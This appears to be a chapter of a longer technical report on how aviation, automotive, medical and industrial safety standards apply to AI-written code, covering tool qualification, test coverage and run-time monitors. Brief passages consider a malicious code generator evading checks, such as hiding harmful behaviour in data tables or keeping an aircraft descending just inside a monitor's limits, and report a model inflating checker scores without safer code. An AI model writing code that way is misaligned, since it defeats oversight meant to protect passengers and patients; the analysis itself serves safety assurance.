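Before an airliner can carry passengers, its manufacturer has to convince a regulator that the software is safe. Most manufacturers do this by following DO-178C, a standard that the US body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in 2011. The standard predates coding agents by more than a decade, but its rules on source code and development tools determine most of what a manufacturer has to do with AI-written code.

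*AMC 20-115D* (2017), issued by the EU aviation regulator EASA, recognises the standard as an acceptable way to meet the EU's aviation software rules. EASA has kept this guidance as close as practicable to that of the FAA, the US regulator. Manufacturers may propose another method, but it must ensure the same level of safety, and EASA must approve it for the product in question. A manufacturer could therefore propose a mediator and a fallback in place of some source review, but the manufacturer would have to show that this is equally safe.

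### Levels A to E

DO-178C gives software a level that depends on the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft. Each level has a number of objectives, and the manufacturer needs evidence for every one. Umer (2025), in *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development*, gives these counts:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Code that the tests must cover |
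|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: multiple deaths and loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Every decision |
| C | Major: much more work for the crew, or physical distress | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 26 | No requirement |
| E | None | None | No requirement |

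The software of a flight control computer is typically Level A. Level A has only nine more objectives than Level C, but it requires independence for 30 objectives, compared with 5 at Level C. Independence means that somebody other than the author verifies the work, or that a tool does the equivalent.

Engineers start from the requirements for the whole system and write high-level requirements for the software. They refine these into low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to program from, and an architecture. Umer's example is an autopilot function that holds the aircraft at a selected altitude. The source code comes only after these steps, and the standard then lists six things to establish about it:

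- it does what the low-level requirements state;
- it fits the architecture;
- tests can verify it;
- it follows the project's coding standard, such as MISRA C++;
- every part of it traces to a low-level requirement;
- it is accurate and consistent, with no arithmetic overflows, unset variables or missed deadlines, for example.

All six apply at Levels A and B, and all except the third apply at Level C. None applies at Level D, where the source code isn't part of the certified design data.

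DO-178C allows either a review or an analysis for these checks. A review is a judgement, usually by a person with a checklist, while an analysis gives repeatable evidence. The standard therefore doesn't require a person to read every line for every purpose. A rule checker can check most of the coding standard's rules, and a sound analyser can rule out overflows. But low-level requirements are usually written in English, and people still do most of the checking of code against them.

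### Tests that have to reach every condition

The strictest coverage rule, for Level A, has the name "modified condition/decision coverage". Ground spoilers, the panels that push an aircraft onto its wheels after landing, make a convenient example. Suppose the program deploys them if:

on the ground AND (spoilers armed OR reverse thrust selected).

The tests must show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself. Four tests are enough:

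| Test | On the ground | Armed | Reverse thrust | Spoilers deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the aircraft is on the ground, tests 1 and 3 only in whether the spoilers are armed, and tests 3 and 4 only in reverse thrust.

Suppose the programmer wrote OR instead of AND, so that armed spoilers deploy in the air. Test 1 executes the line that deploys the spoilers, which is all that Level C requires, and it passes. Level B also requires a test in which the spoilers stay retracted, but a test with all three conditions false meets that requirement and also passes. Test 2 fails and exposes the mistake.

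Engineers have to derive these tests from the requirements, not from the code. If the tests leave some code unexecuted, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. Coverage analysis is therefore one of the few routine checks for behaviour that nobody asked for. If generated code contained a harmful branch that ran only after a certain date, the analysis would show that no test had executed it. But a careful adversary could avoid the branch and put the harmful behaviour into a table of numbers that the program reads on every run.

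At Level A, if the compiler adds machine code that doesn't correspond directly to any source statement, engineers also have to verify that code separately.

### Choices that nobody asked the generator to make

If the requirements for altitude hold don't specify what happens when two altitude sensors disagree, a language model writing the function still has to produce something for that case, and it might average the two readings.

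DO-178C calls a requirement "derived" if it doesn't trace to a higher-level requirement or if it adds behaviour beyond what the higher-level ones specify. Engineers must write derived requirements down and pass them to the people who assess the safety of the whole system. Averaging the sensor readings is a derived requirement, even if nobody noticed the choice.

The safety assessors may have information that the generator lacked, for example that a sensor can keep reporting the same altitude if ice blocks its air inlet. The average of the two sensors' readings then shows only half of the real deviation, so when the aircraft is 100 feet too low, altitude hold corrects for only 50 feet. The assessors might prefer that the software disconnect the autopilot and warn the crew.

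A programmer who makes a choice like this may at least remember making it. With AI-written code, somebody has to find the choice in the source, or notice that no test has executed the lines that handle the disagreement. A monitor can't help much, because engineers write its rules from the same requirements, which don't mention the case. Engineers could instruct the model to list its assumptions, and an honest model's list would give a reviewer a useful start, but the reviewer couldn't tell from the list alone whether it was complete.

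*AI-Based Tooling* (Charrier, 2026), a talk by an engineer at the avionics software company Wind River, suggests also using AI in the opposite direction, to identify what existing code is for and write the matching requirements. That could bring hidden choices to the assessors' attention. But if a model writes the low-level requirements from the code, the code will comply with them almost by definition, which makes the first of the six checks worthless.

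### When a tool needs qualification

A manufacturer has to qualify a tool if the tool eliminates, reduces or automates a step that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies the tool's output as the standard demands. DO-330, a companion standard, sets out how. There are five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. The level depends on what the tool does and on the level of the software:

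| What the tool does | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the airborne software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Checks software, and the result also justifies skipping some other step | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Only checks software | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The first row is much stricter because a tool that writes code can put an error into the aircraft, while a tool that checks code can only miss one that is already there.

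Qualifying a tool at TQL-1 is much like approving Level A software. The tool's developers need requirements, a design, reviewed source code and thorough tests for the tool itself. At TQL-5, the user mainly has to specify what the tool should do and show by testing that it does this in the environment where the project will use it.

Some code generators are qualified at TQL-1. The best known is SCADE's KCG, which translates diagrams of a control system into C. Engineers review the diagrams and can then skip much of the C code review, because the qualification shows that KCG translates each kind of diagram element correctly.

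### A language model that writes Level A code

To install a language model's Level A code without verifying it, a manufacturer would have to qualify the model at TQL-1, which looks unachievable. KCG has a precise specification of the right output for each input, whereas countless different programs could be acceptable answers to a prompt in English. Nobody can trace a model's billions of parameters to requirements or review them as source code. Charrier adds that AI output is probabilistic, which conflicts with a process that relies on predictability, and that it may be impossible to estimate how often a tool makes mistakes.

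The randomness is probably the smaller problem. Developers can hold a model's random choices constant so that the same prompt always produces the same program, but this doesn't make the program safer, because it can still be wrong.

Alternatively, a manufacturer can leave the model unqualified and verify everything it writes. DO-178C already permits this for any software level and any model. The model is then treated like a human programmer, whose code also needs complete verification. Manufacturers already handle most compilers this way, by testing the machine code they produce.

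However, the manufacturer loses most of the saving it hoped for. At the rates Fagan reported for inspections at IBM, reviewing a 10,000-line component takes almost 600 person-hours. If the model rewrote the component every week, the reviews would take about 31,000 hours a year, or full-time work for about 17 people. DO-178C doesn't prescribe Fagan's method, and analysis tools could take over part of the work, but the manufacturer would still have to repeat the work for every version.

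Writing code is also a fairly small part of such a project. The flight control company that Umer studied has 5 to 10 developers, in a team that also includes up to 10 system engineers, up to 10 people who build simulators and test environments, and up to 20 who handle configuration, quality assurance, testing and certification. Developers make up about a fifth of the team, so most of it would still be needed even if an AI system did all their programming.

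It isn't clear from the standard whether an engineer who prompts a model counts as the author of the resulting code, and therefore whether a review by that engineer would be independent. It would be prudent to assume that the engineer is the author and have somebody else do the review, because an engineer who misunderstood something when writing the prompt is likely to misunderstand it again when reading the code.

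A second AI system could do the review, but the manufacturer would have to qualify it as a verification tool unless someone repeated its work. TQL-5 is a far more realistic goal than TQL-1 because it requires no evidence about how developers built the tool. The difficulty is specifying what the tool detects. A regulator would want to know which defects an AI reviewer missed, even if it missed as few in flight software as Farrag's did in short functions.

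### Using a proof instead of a review

Formal proof lets manufacturers rely on a checking tool without relying on the generator. DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, lets them use mathematical analysis to meet many objectives that would otherwise require reviews, and some that would require tests. A language model can then write the code and even the proof, while a qualified prover checks whether the proof is valid. The prover only checks software, so it must be qualified to TQL-5, or to TQL-4 if its result replaces other steps.

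The supplement's conditions address several weaknesses of AI-written proofs. The manufacturer must show that the method is sound and justify every assumption. If proof replaces tests, the usual coverage measurements no longer exist, so the manufacturer must instead show that the proof fully covers each requirement, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the code contains no unintended data flows or dead code. A contract that is always true, or one that leaves out half of the intended behaviour, should fail these conditions.

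Proof doesn't replace all testing. Engineers still have to run the executable on the real computer and review the formal contracts against the English requirements.

### What EASA and the FAA have said about AI tools

*EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, applies the principle behind DO-178C's tool rule to AI. Tools whose outputs are "fully and independently verified" may not need qualification. If an organisation relies on an output in a safety-related activity without such verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

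The word "independently" could make the requirements stricter for AI-written code than for human code. DO-178C lets the author of Level C code verify it, at least for the source code objectives, but EASA's sentence, applied literally, would require a separate reviewer for Level C code from an unqualified model. However, the paper is a contribution to an international discussion, not a regulation, so one shouldn't read too much into a single word.

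EASA also warns in the paper that placing a human "in the loop" to oversee an AI system in operation is not enough. The warning applies just as well to source review, because reviewers at the company He and colleagues studied approved more changes without comment as their workload grew.

Most of EASA's other work on AI concerns systems that use AI in flight. In June, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI, with comments open until 12 August. The new issue adds guidance on reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists "AI-based tools" as a separate stream of work for 2024 to 2027, alongside the concept paper and the rulemaking.

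*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the opening chapters of the concept paper's Proposed Issue 03, reports that the paper allows off-the-shelf models such as language models under strict limits on criticality. The paper accepts that nobody can trace a trained model's behaviour to requirements, and in place of that tracing it uses a precise description of the conditions in which the model may operate. AI-written source code doesn't need this substitute, because engineers can trace it line by line like any other code.

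Binding rules are still some way off. In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed AI regulations, which cover systems that assist people or cooperate with them. The comment period ended in March 2026, and EASA's responses were still pending in September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will adapt the general rules to each area of aviation. Developers are already building AI tools for certification. One of the ten finalists in EASA's September competition helps engineers work through the requirements a product must meet.

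The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* also deals mainly with AI on board aircraft. Its first principle is to use existing safety requirements and methods unless they prove inadequate. It treats AI as an algorithm or a computer, not as a human, so the designer remains responsible for whatever the AI produces. It also gives a precedent for machine-made designs in ACAS X, the newest collision avoidance standard, which uses risk models that engineers developed with machine learning. The previous standard used rules that engineers had worked out from scenarios.

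These principles suggest that DO-178C applies to AI-written code in its current form. In *BWB and AI*, the aviation consultancy JDA Solutions reaches a similar conclusion about AI-based aircraft design. It finds no FAA rule or advisory circular on the subject and expects the FAA to treat AI output as design data that must meet the existing requirements. This is one firm's reading, not an FAA decision, but it agrees with the roadmap.

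A new standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US, will not change this. It covers aviation products that implement AI, meaning those that contain a trained model. A flight control program that a language model wrote in C contains no trained model, so the program stays under DO-178C and the language model stays under the tool rule. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), slides from a June workshop on Linux in safety-critical systems, says the standard is planned for publication at the end of 2026.

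### Credit for partitions and monitors

EASA recommends run-time protection in addition to source review, even when every review is complete. Its guidance lists foreseeable errors such as overflows, division by zero, corrupted memory and timing problems. Engineers should identify a remedy for each and specify the error handling in the requirements. For Levels A and B, EASA recommends considering run-time protection because static analysis or probabilistic arguments alone may not be enough. The error handling also needs careful review, as the loss of Ariane 5 showed.

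DO-178C also lets developers reduce the work on less critical software by isolating it from more critical software in a separate partition. ARINC 653 operating systems provide this isolation. If a Level D cabin display and a Level A flight control program share a computer without partitions, the display needs Level A evidence too, because a fault in it could corrupt the flight controls. With partitions, each component keeps its own level. The software that enforces the partitions must meet the level of the most critical component.

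Safety monitoring can lower the software level of the function it monitors. Suppose a language model writes the code for an altitude-hold function. If the function commanded a dive close to the ground, the result could be catastrophic, so the code is Level A. If it only switched itself off with a warning, the pilots would fly by hand, and the safety assessors might rate that failure as major, which is Level C.

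Engineers then add a monitor that disconnects the autopilot when the commanded pitch or the descent rate goes beyond a limit. A wrong command now leads to the loss of the function instead of a dive, and DO-178C allows the monitored software to take the level that fits its loss. The manufacturer has to establish three things:

- the monitor itself has the level of the worst failure it guards against, here Level A;
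- it detects the faults it is meant to detect under all necessary conditions;
- no single failure can both cause the dangerous command and disable the monitor or the disconnection.

The second is the hardest to show for AI-written code, because nobody knows in advance what kinds of mistakes the generator will make. It helps to define the faults by their effects. The code may compute a wrong pitch command in thousands of ways, but the monitor only has to detect that the command is outside the limit.

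ARP4754, the standard that aircraft makers use to assign levels across a whole system, limits how far a component's level can drop. If a catastrophe requires two independent components to fail, the manufacturer may develop one to Level A and the other to Level C or higher, or both to Level B. With a good monitor, altitude hold can therefore drop from Level A to Level C but no further. If the worst outcome is only hazardous, the lowest level allowed for the second component is Level D.

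ASTM F3269 describes an architecture of this kind in more detail. ASTM first wrote it for drones in 2017 and later extended it to aircraft in general. It follows the Simplex pattern, with an untrusted "complex function", a monitor and a trusted recovery function. The monitor, the switch, the recovery function and the component that supplies their data need evidence as strong as the danger requires, while the complex function can have weaker evidence. A manufacturer that uses F3269 still has to go through the rest of the certification process and agree with the regulator on the assurance level of each part.

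### What people still have to read

The monitor reduces the source review of altitude hold but doesn't end it:

| Check on the source code | Altitude hold (Level C) | Monitor (Level A) |
|---|---|---|
| Does what the low-level requirements state | Yes | Yes, independently |
| Fits the architecture | Yes | Yes, independently |
| Tests can verify it | No | Yes |
| Follows the coding standard | Yes | Yes |
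| Traces to requirements | Yes | Yes |
| Is accurate and consistent | Yes | Yes, independently |

Altitude hold must still meet 62 objectives instead of 71. The manufacturer saves mainly on independent reviewers and tests. If a function's failure could be hazardous at worst, a monitor could lower the AI-written code to Level D. DO-178C sets no objectives for reviewing source code at that level, so only the monitor's code would need careful review. This is the closest the current rules come to replacing source review with a run-time check.

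The credit for the monitor assumes that errors in the software are honest mistakes. DO-178C addresses errors, while separate aviation security standards cover deliberate attacks. An honest mistake in altitude hold will usually either be harmless or exceed the monitor's limits. A malicious generator that knew the limits could write code that keeps the aircraft descending just inside them, so the monitor would also have to compare the altitude with the one the pilots selected. The argument for Level D, where nobody has to read the code, is therefore weakest if the generator may be malicious.

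### Regenerating software that regulators have approved

Changes to approved software require a change impact analysis, in which engineers work out what each change affects and what they have to verify again. EASA's list of changes to consider includes changes to the requirements, design, code, processor and development tools, such as a new version of a tool. If a language model has rewritten a component completely, the analysis will be short, but engineers will have many things to verify again.

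EASA also expects crews or mechanics to be able to verify the part number of software they load into an aircraft, and it expects safeguards against accidentally switching on the loading function in cruise. If every aircraft had its own version of a program, each version would need its own part number and evidence.

Existing projects change their software much less often than an AI system could. The company in Umer's study had released a new version of its flight control software about once a year. It then tried Scrum, which divides work into short cycles, on a Level A project and compared it with a similar conventional project. The Scrum project took 76% less effort per requirement and had less than half as many defects relative to the size of the software, while still meeting every Level A objective. The comparison covered only two projects at one company, so it can't establish how much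 of the improvement was due to Scrum.

Even so, verification took more effort than before, because the team had to repeat much of it in every cycle and the developers kept restructuring the code. A generator that rewrites whole components would add to that effort. If the AI-written component sits behind a monitor that doesn't change, the Level A evidence for the monitor stays valid, provided the impact analysis confirms that the new code doesn't affect the monitor. The manufacturer then repeats only the Level C work on the regenerated component, including reading its source code.

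## Approval in cars, medical devices and industrial plants

Car manufacturers follow ISO 26262, medical device manufacturers follow IEC 62304, and builders of industrial control systems follow IEC 61508, the general standard that ISO 26262 adapts to cars. Like DO-178C, all three are older than coding agents. Manufacturers get different amounts of credit under each standard for using an independent monitor, and car manufacturers get the most.

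### Which car software people have to read

ISO 26262 is not a law, and vehicle approval doesn't depend on it. According to *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electronics industry association ZVEI, manufacturers follow it because most supply contracts require it and because German law makes a carmaker pay for damage unless it can prove that it used state-of-the-art methods. The first authoritative ruling on AI-written car software might therefore come from a judge after an accident.

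The standard grades each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the dangerous situation arises, and how hard it is for the driver to stay in control. The result is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the lowest, to D. Hazards below A need only ordinary quality management, abbreviated QM. The 2018 edition grades methods of checking code like this:

| Method | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
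|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk-through | Highly recommended | Recommended | No recommendation | No recommendation |
| Inspection | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Static code analysis | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Formal verification | No recommendation | No recommendation | Recommended | Recommended |

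In a walk-through, the author leads colleagues through the code. An inspection follows a stricter procedure, of the kind Fagan introduced.

Even a "highly recommended" method isn't compulsory. The manufacturer must choose and justify a suitable combination of methods, so it could argue that a proof makes inspecting the same code unnecessary. NVIDIA's *Traceability to ISO 26262* describes a process in which proof replaces some of the review. Engineers write requirements as SPARK contracts, and GNATprove checks the code against them. Only code outside the proof needs an extra peer review and has to stay within a complexity limit. People still check that all the requirements are correct and complete, and they inspect the code wherever a requirement has no formal version.

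According to ZVEI, reviewers are usually project members other than the author. Auditors then check that the company followed its process, and a safety assessor judges the whole case, relying largely on the audits and review results. If reviewers approved AI-written code without reading it properly, the assessor might never find out.

### When a tool that writes car software needs qualification

ISO 26262 classifies a tool by two questions. Could an error in the tool put a fault into safety-related software, or hide one? If so, how likely is it that somebody will prevent or detect the error? The answers give a Tool Confidence Level (TCL):

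| Chance of preventing or detecting the tool's error | Level | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| High | TCL1 | Not needed |
| Medium | TCL2 | Needed |
| Low | TCL3 | Needed, with stricter methods at some ASILs |

A language model that writes brake software can introduce a fault, so its tool confidence level (TCL) depends on how its output is checked. If engineers inspect, analyse and test everything it writes, they can argue for TCL1 and use the model without qualifying it, much as in aviation. The model is rated TCL3 if they rely on only a few tests.

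Qualifying it would then be difficult. AdaCore, which sells tools for the Ada language, lists validating the tool and developing it to a safety standard among the accepted methods. ISO 26262 highly recommends these two for a TCL3 tool at ASIL D. No major language model was developed to a safety standard. Validation is more realistic for a narrow task, but it applies to only one version of the tool in one configuration, so a supplier that updates its model every few months would keep invalidating the evidence.

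An automatic checker can also make detection look better than it is. *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding assistant built for the car supplier AUMOVIO and scored with simple pattern checkers based on the company's coding rules. In 574 C functions, the best AI configuration broke an average of 1.22 rules per function, compared with 2.45 for the engineers' production code.

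That doesn't mean the AI-written code was safer. A function scores better on these checkers if it tests whether each pointer is valid before using it, and the model added such tests everywhere. The engineers often left them out because another part of the program already guaranteed a valid pointer. In C++, where the rules are more about the company's own design conventions, the engineers did better, with 0.84 violations against 1.25 for the best AI configuration. Zinovyeva and colleagues conclude that a model can improve its score without writing safer code, and warn that the extra tests use memory and make timing harder to analyze. A high score from such a checker would therefore be poor evidence for TCL1.

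### Splitting a requirement between two elements

A carmaker can split a safety requirement between two independent elements and develop each to a lower level than one element would need alone. ISO 26262 calls this ASIL decomposition and permits these splits:

| Original level | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| D | C and A, B and B, or D and QM |
| C | B and A, or C and QM |
| B | A and A, or B and QM |
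| A | A and QM |

For an AI-written function with a monitor, the most useful split assigns level D to the monitor and QM to the function. The monitor must then be able to ensure safety by itself. ISO 26262 sets no requirements for reading the QM function's source code, though the company's ordinary quality process probably does. In aviation, a monitor can lower the most critical function only from Level A to Level C, where somebody still has to check the code against its requirements.

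The two elements must be independent, so that no single cause can make both fail. Two copies of the same program don't qualify, and two programs from the same language model might not either, because they may fail in the same situations. The simplest remedy is to have people write the monitor or to prove its code correct.

If the function and the monitor share a processor, the manufacturer must also show freedom from interference, which means that the function can't disrupt the monitor through memory, timing or communication. ZVEI recommends building the mechanism that prevents interference to the highest safety level used on the computer. One simple method stores every important value twice, the second time with each bit inverted. If a stray write changes 0110 to 0111, the value no longer matches its inverted copy, 1001, and the software detects the error.

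This works well against accidents, but a malicious function could overwrite both copies so that they still match. Levels C and D typically call for hardware memory protection, which prevents the write and so is a much better choice for code from an untrusted generator. AbsInt, which sells the Astrée analyser, points out that ISO 26262 also lists static analysis as a way to show that software causes no memory faults.

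### Three levels of engine monitoring

Carmakers were using run-time monitors long before AI systems wrote code. The best-known design is E-Gas, named after the German term for an electronic accelerator pedal. Texas Instruments (2023) attributes it to a German car industry working group and describes it as a well-trusted architecture that can suit systems other than engines.

An electronic accelerator pedal replaces the cable to the engine with software that reads the pedal and decides how much torque the engine should produce. A fault in that software could make the car accelerate by itself. E-Gas divides the work into three levels.

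**Level 1** runs the engine. Suppose the driver presses the pedal lightly, and the correct torque is 60 newton metres (Nm). A mistake in the AI-written code makes the software supply enough air and fuel for 150 Nm.

**Level 2** is separate software that checks the result. It reads the pedal sensors itself and calculates the most torque the driver could reasonably be asking for, say 80 Nm including a margin. It also estimates the actual torque from engine measurements, in this case 150 Nm. Because this is above 80 Nm, Level 2 waits briefly to rule out a momentary disturbance and then cuts the torque.

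**Level 3** checks the processor, because a faulty processor might compare the two numbers in level 2 wrongly or not run level 2 at all. A separate monitoring chip sends the processor a test question many times a second. To answer, the processor has to perform known calculations and show that the level 2 program ran in the right order. If the answers are wrong or late, the chip switches off the engine's power stages independently of the processor.

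Texas Instruments leaves the details of each level to the system designer. The manufacturer has to build levels 2 and 3 carefully and protect them from level 1, but an AI system could then rewrite level 1 without changing either of them.

The car parts supplier Marelli (2022) describes an electric powertrain with the same kind of torque monitoring. Unwanted excess torque, in driving or regenerative braking, is an ASIL D hazard in this system. The safe state is a torque close to zero until the driver switches the car off. The carmaker calculates the reference torque, and Marelli's system produces and monitors it. If the carmaker's software calculated the wrong reference, a monitor that only compared the actual torque with that reference would not detect the error. The pump's defect B, the mixed-up orders, is the same problem.

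### IEC 62304 and medical device software

IEC 62304 sorts medical software into three classes. These are the definitions since its 2015 amendment, in simplified form:

| Class | Harm the software could contribute to | Checks on each software unit |
|---|---|---|
| A | No unacceptable risk | None required |
| B | Injury, but not serious injury | Verification against acceptance criteria |
| C | Death or serious injury | As for B, with further criteria such as the order of events, fault handling and memory use |

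The standard doesn't require a person to read the code in any class. For classes B and C, the manufacturer must choose its verification methods and criteria and record the results. It could use source review, static analysis, tests or a mixture, if the methods suit the criteria.

To determine the class, the manufacturer must assume that the software will fail. A generator's record of writing good or bad code therefore can't change the class.

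IEC 62304 also has no equivalent of the tool levels in aviation and cars, but it requires manufacturers to plan and control the tools that could affect their software. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality rules have incorporated ISO 13485, which requires manufacturers to validate the software they use in their quality system, with effort proportionate to the risk. A coding agent probably needs little validation if the manufacturer verifies all the code it writes, and much more if the manufacturer relies on the agent's own tests.

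Protection outside the software can lower its class. Under the original 2006 edition, this protection had to be hardware and could lower the class by only one step. Since the amendment, a separate software system or a hospital procedure can also provide it, and the class depends on the remaining risk. Manufacturers can also give part of the software a lower class if they separate it from the rest and explain why the separation works.

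### The pump with a hardware rate limiter

An overdose from the invented infusion pump could kill a patient, so its controller is in class C. Suppose engineers add an electronic circuit, independent of the controller, that limits the motor to 20 mL/h.

The limiter circuit prevents most of the overdose from defect A, which delivers 50 mL/h after an occlusion alarm. But a patient with an order for 5 mL/h could still receive four times that rate, which might be fatal with morphine. The limiter does not change the 8 mL/h delivered by defect B, and it does nothing when the controller stops sending commands (defect C). The controller therefore stays in class C.

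Suppose the nurse sets the limiter for each patient with a separate dial, here to 6 mL/h, and another circuit sounds an alarm if the motor stops during an infusion. The largest possible overdose is then 20%, and the alarm protects against defect C if a nurse can arrive in time. If doctors judge that the remaining harm can't be serious, the controller moves to class B. If they judge the remaining risk acceptable, it moves to class A, and IEC 62304 no longer requires verification of its individual units.

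If the limiter holds the motor at 6 mL/h when the controller exceeds the limit, the patient keeps receiving the drug. If it cuts the power instead, the interruption could kill some patients, and the controller stays in class C. None of these measures deals with defect D, the leak of patient records, which the manufacturer has to handle under separate cybersecurity requirements.

The limiter can reduce what IEC 62304 requires of the developers, but it does not reduce the documentation the FDA expects. Under the agency's 2023 guidance on device software, a manufacturer should submit "enhanced" documentation if a software failure could probably lead to death or serious injury, and it should assess this before taking any protective measures into account. Even with a perfect limiter, the pump would need enhanced documentation, which includes a detailed software design and records of unit tests.

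The FDA doesn't normally ask for source code in a submission, but in 2010 it offered infusion pump manufacturers the option of submitting their code for analysis by its own experts. *How to Get Your AI-Generated, Vibe-Coded Medical Device FDA-Cleared* (2026), an article from the consultancy Innolitics, says that the agency never sees the code, which is too strong, at least for infusion pumps.

### What the FDA has published about generative AI

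The FDA doesn't seem to have issued any statement in 2025 or 2026 specifically about AI-written device code. Its recent work concerns AI inside devices. *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) defines a generative AI-enabled device as one in which generative AI is integral to the output or functionality. A pump that runs conventional C code written by a language model falls outside this definition because the pump itself contains no generative AI.

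In August 2026 the FDA released *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper rather than draft or final guidance, and took comments until 19 October. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) groups the FDA paper's 26 questions under risk assessment, evaluation before approval, monitoring afterwards, files on foundation models, and AI agents. None of these headings covers how a manufacturer writes its code. For now, the ordinary rules for device software apply to AI-written code by default.

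### IEC 61508 and industrial plants

IEC 61508 has four Safety Integrity Levels (SILs), from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. Its tables recommend techniques for each:

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design review | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Walk-through of the software | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
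| Formal inspection | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Formal proof | No recommendation | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |

Engineers who leave out a highly recommended technique have to record their reasons and agree on them with the assessor. A company that wanted to replace the inspection of AI-written SIL 3 code with a proof would therefore have to persuade one particular assessor, as in the car industry.

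The standard sorts development tools into three classes. T1 tools, such as text editors, contribute nothing to the executable code by themselves. T2 tools check the software and can miss a fault but not create one. T3 tools produce output that can end up in the executable. AdaCore's *High Assurance Software Solutions for the Automotive Industry* reports that the company's compiler is qualified at T3 and its SPARK proof tool at T2. A coding agent belongs in T3, even if it comes as an extension to a text editor.

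A T3 tool needs evidence that it conforms to its specification or documentation, and a language model has no specification or documentation precise enough for such a check. IEC 61508 accepts missing evidence if the manufacturer has effective measures to control failures that the tool's faults cause in the running system. The standard's example is a second version of the code, generated differently, that exposes errors in the first. An independent monitor looks like another reasonable measure. The provision gives unusually direct support for using a run-time check when nobody can show that the tool is reliable, but the requirements for verifying the code still apply.

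### How an independent shutdown system earns credit

The greatest relief in an industrial plant comes from keeping the control program separate from the shutdown system. Suppose a chemical reactor's vessel can burst if the pressure gets too high, and the company will tolerate no more than one burst in 5,000 years. An AI-written control program lets the pressure get too high about once every 10 years. The shutdown system may then fail on at most one in 500 of those occasions:

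10/5,000 = 1/500.

This falls within SIL 2, which covers systems that fail between once in 100 and once in 1,000 demands. If the shutdown system has its own sensors, logic and valves, the company can treat the control program as outside IEC 61508. The standard then doesn't require anyone to read the program's source code.

The control program's reliability still matters. If a regenerated version makes a dangerous mistake once a year, the shutdown system can be allowed to fail no more than once in 5,000 demands, which requires SIL 3. The company also has to support the failure rate it claims for the program with data such as operating experience, which a week-old program doesn't have. It would be safer to assume from the start that the control program is unreliable and design the shutdown system accordingly.

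A company also can't claim a dangerous failure rate below one in 100,000 hours (about 11 years) for such a program unless it builds the control system to the standard. It may therefore be able to claim only the same rate for a carefully reviewed program as for a mediocre one, so reading every line would bring little formal benefit, though it could still prevent expensive shutdowns.

The infusion pump can't use this arrangement as easily, because its monitor needs the patient's order as well as its own sensors.

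### The draft ISO 22440

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety (ISO/IEC, 2024). It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and the use of AI, including coding agents, to design and develop safety functions.

TS 22440 is its more detailed successor. According to BSI, the British standards body, the specification's scope includes the use of AI to design, develop and verify safety-related functions. Appendix C of the draft covers the classification and qualification of AI tools, according to ELISA. It could settle whether language models should be classified with compilers or in a separate category.

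The document was still a draft in June 2026, when ELISA presented it, and there is no sign it has been published since. ISO/IEC registered its second part as a project in May 2024. It will be a technical specification, which has less standing than a full international standard. Companies can't yet rely on its appendix to qualify a coding agent.

### Whether the standards assume a human author

In *AI Hallucination Cases*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) argues that code from a language model can't satisfy IEC 61508, ISO 26262 or DO-178C. IEC 61508 alone has more than 50 documentation requirements for software. A model might generate a report that they had all been met, but no one would take it seriously. As far as Ladkin knows, none of these standards provides for AI-written code.

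The consultancy Innolitics takes the opposite view and argues that code is never compliant by itself, whoever writes it, because compliance depends on the supporting evidence. The FDA has already accepted agile development and other methods that people once thought it would reject. Innolitics sells help with such approvals, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

The two sides agree more than they seem to. Innolitics concedes that a model can't produce a complete, traceable risk file from nothing, and Ladkin mainly objects to trusting the model's own account of the evidence. If people or qualified tools supply the evidence, these standards don't appear to forbid AI-written code. Car companies have used rule-based code generators since the 1990s, though engineers can review the design models those generators work from.

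Rules about AI inside a product don't settle whether AI-written software can be approved. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (2019) concludes that IEC 61508 can't be used to verify neural networks, because the standard doesn't recommend AI techniques. But Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, trace the difficulty to trained models themselves, because nobody can fully specify a task such as recognising pedestrians or read a neural network as one reads a program. When people can't interpret a component that has a specification, only about a quarter of ISO 26262's recommended verification methods still apply, weighted by how strongly the standard recommends them. AI-written C code can have a complete specification, and people can read it, so in principle all the methods remain available.

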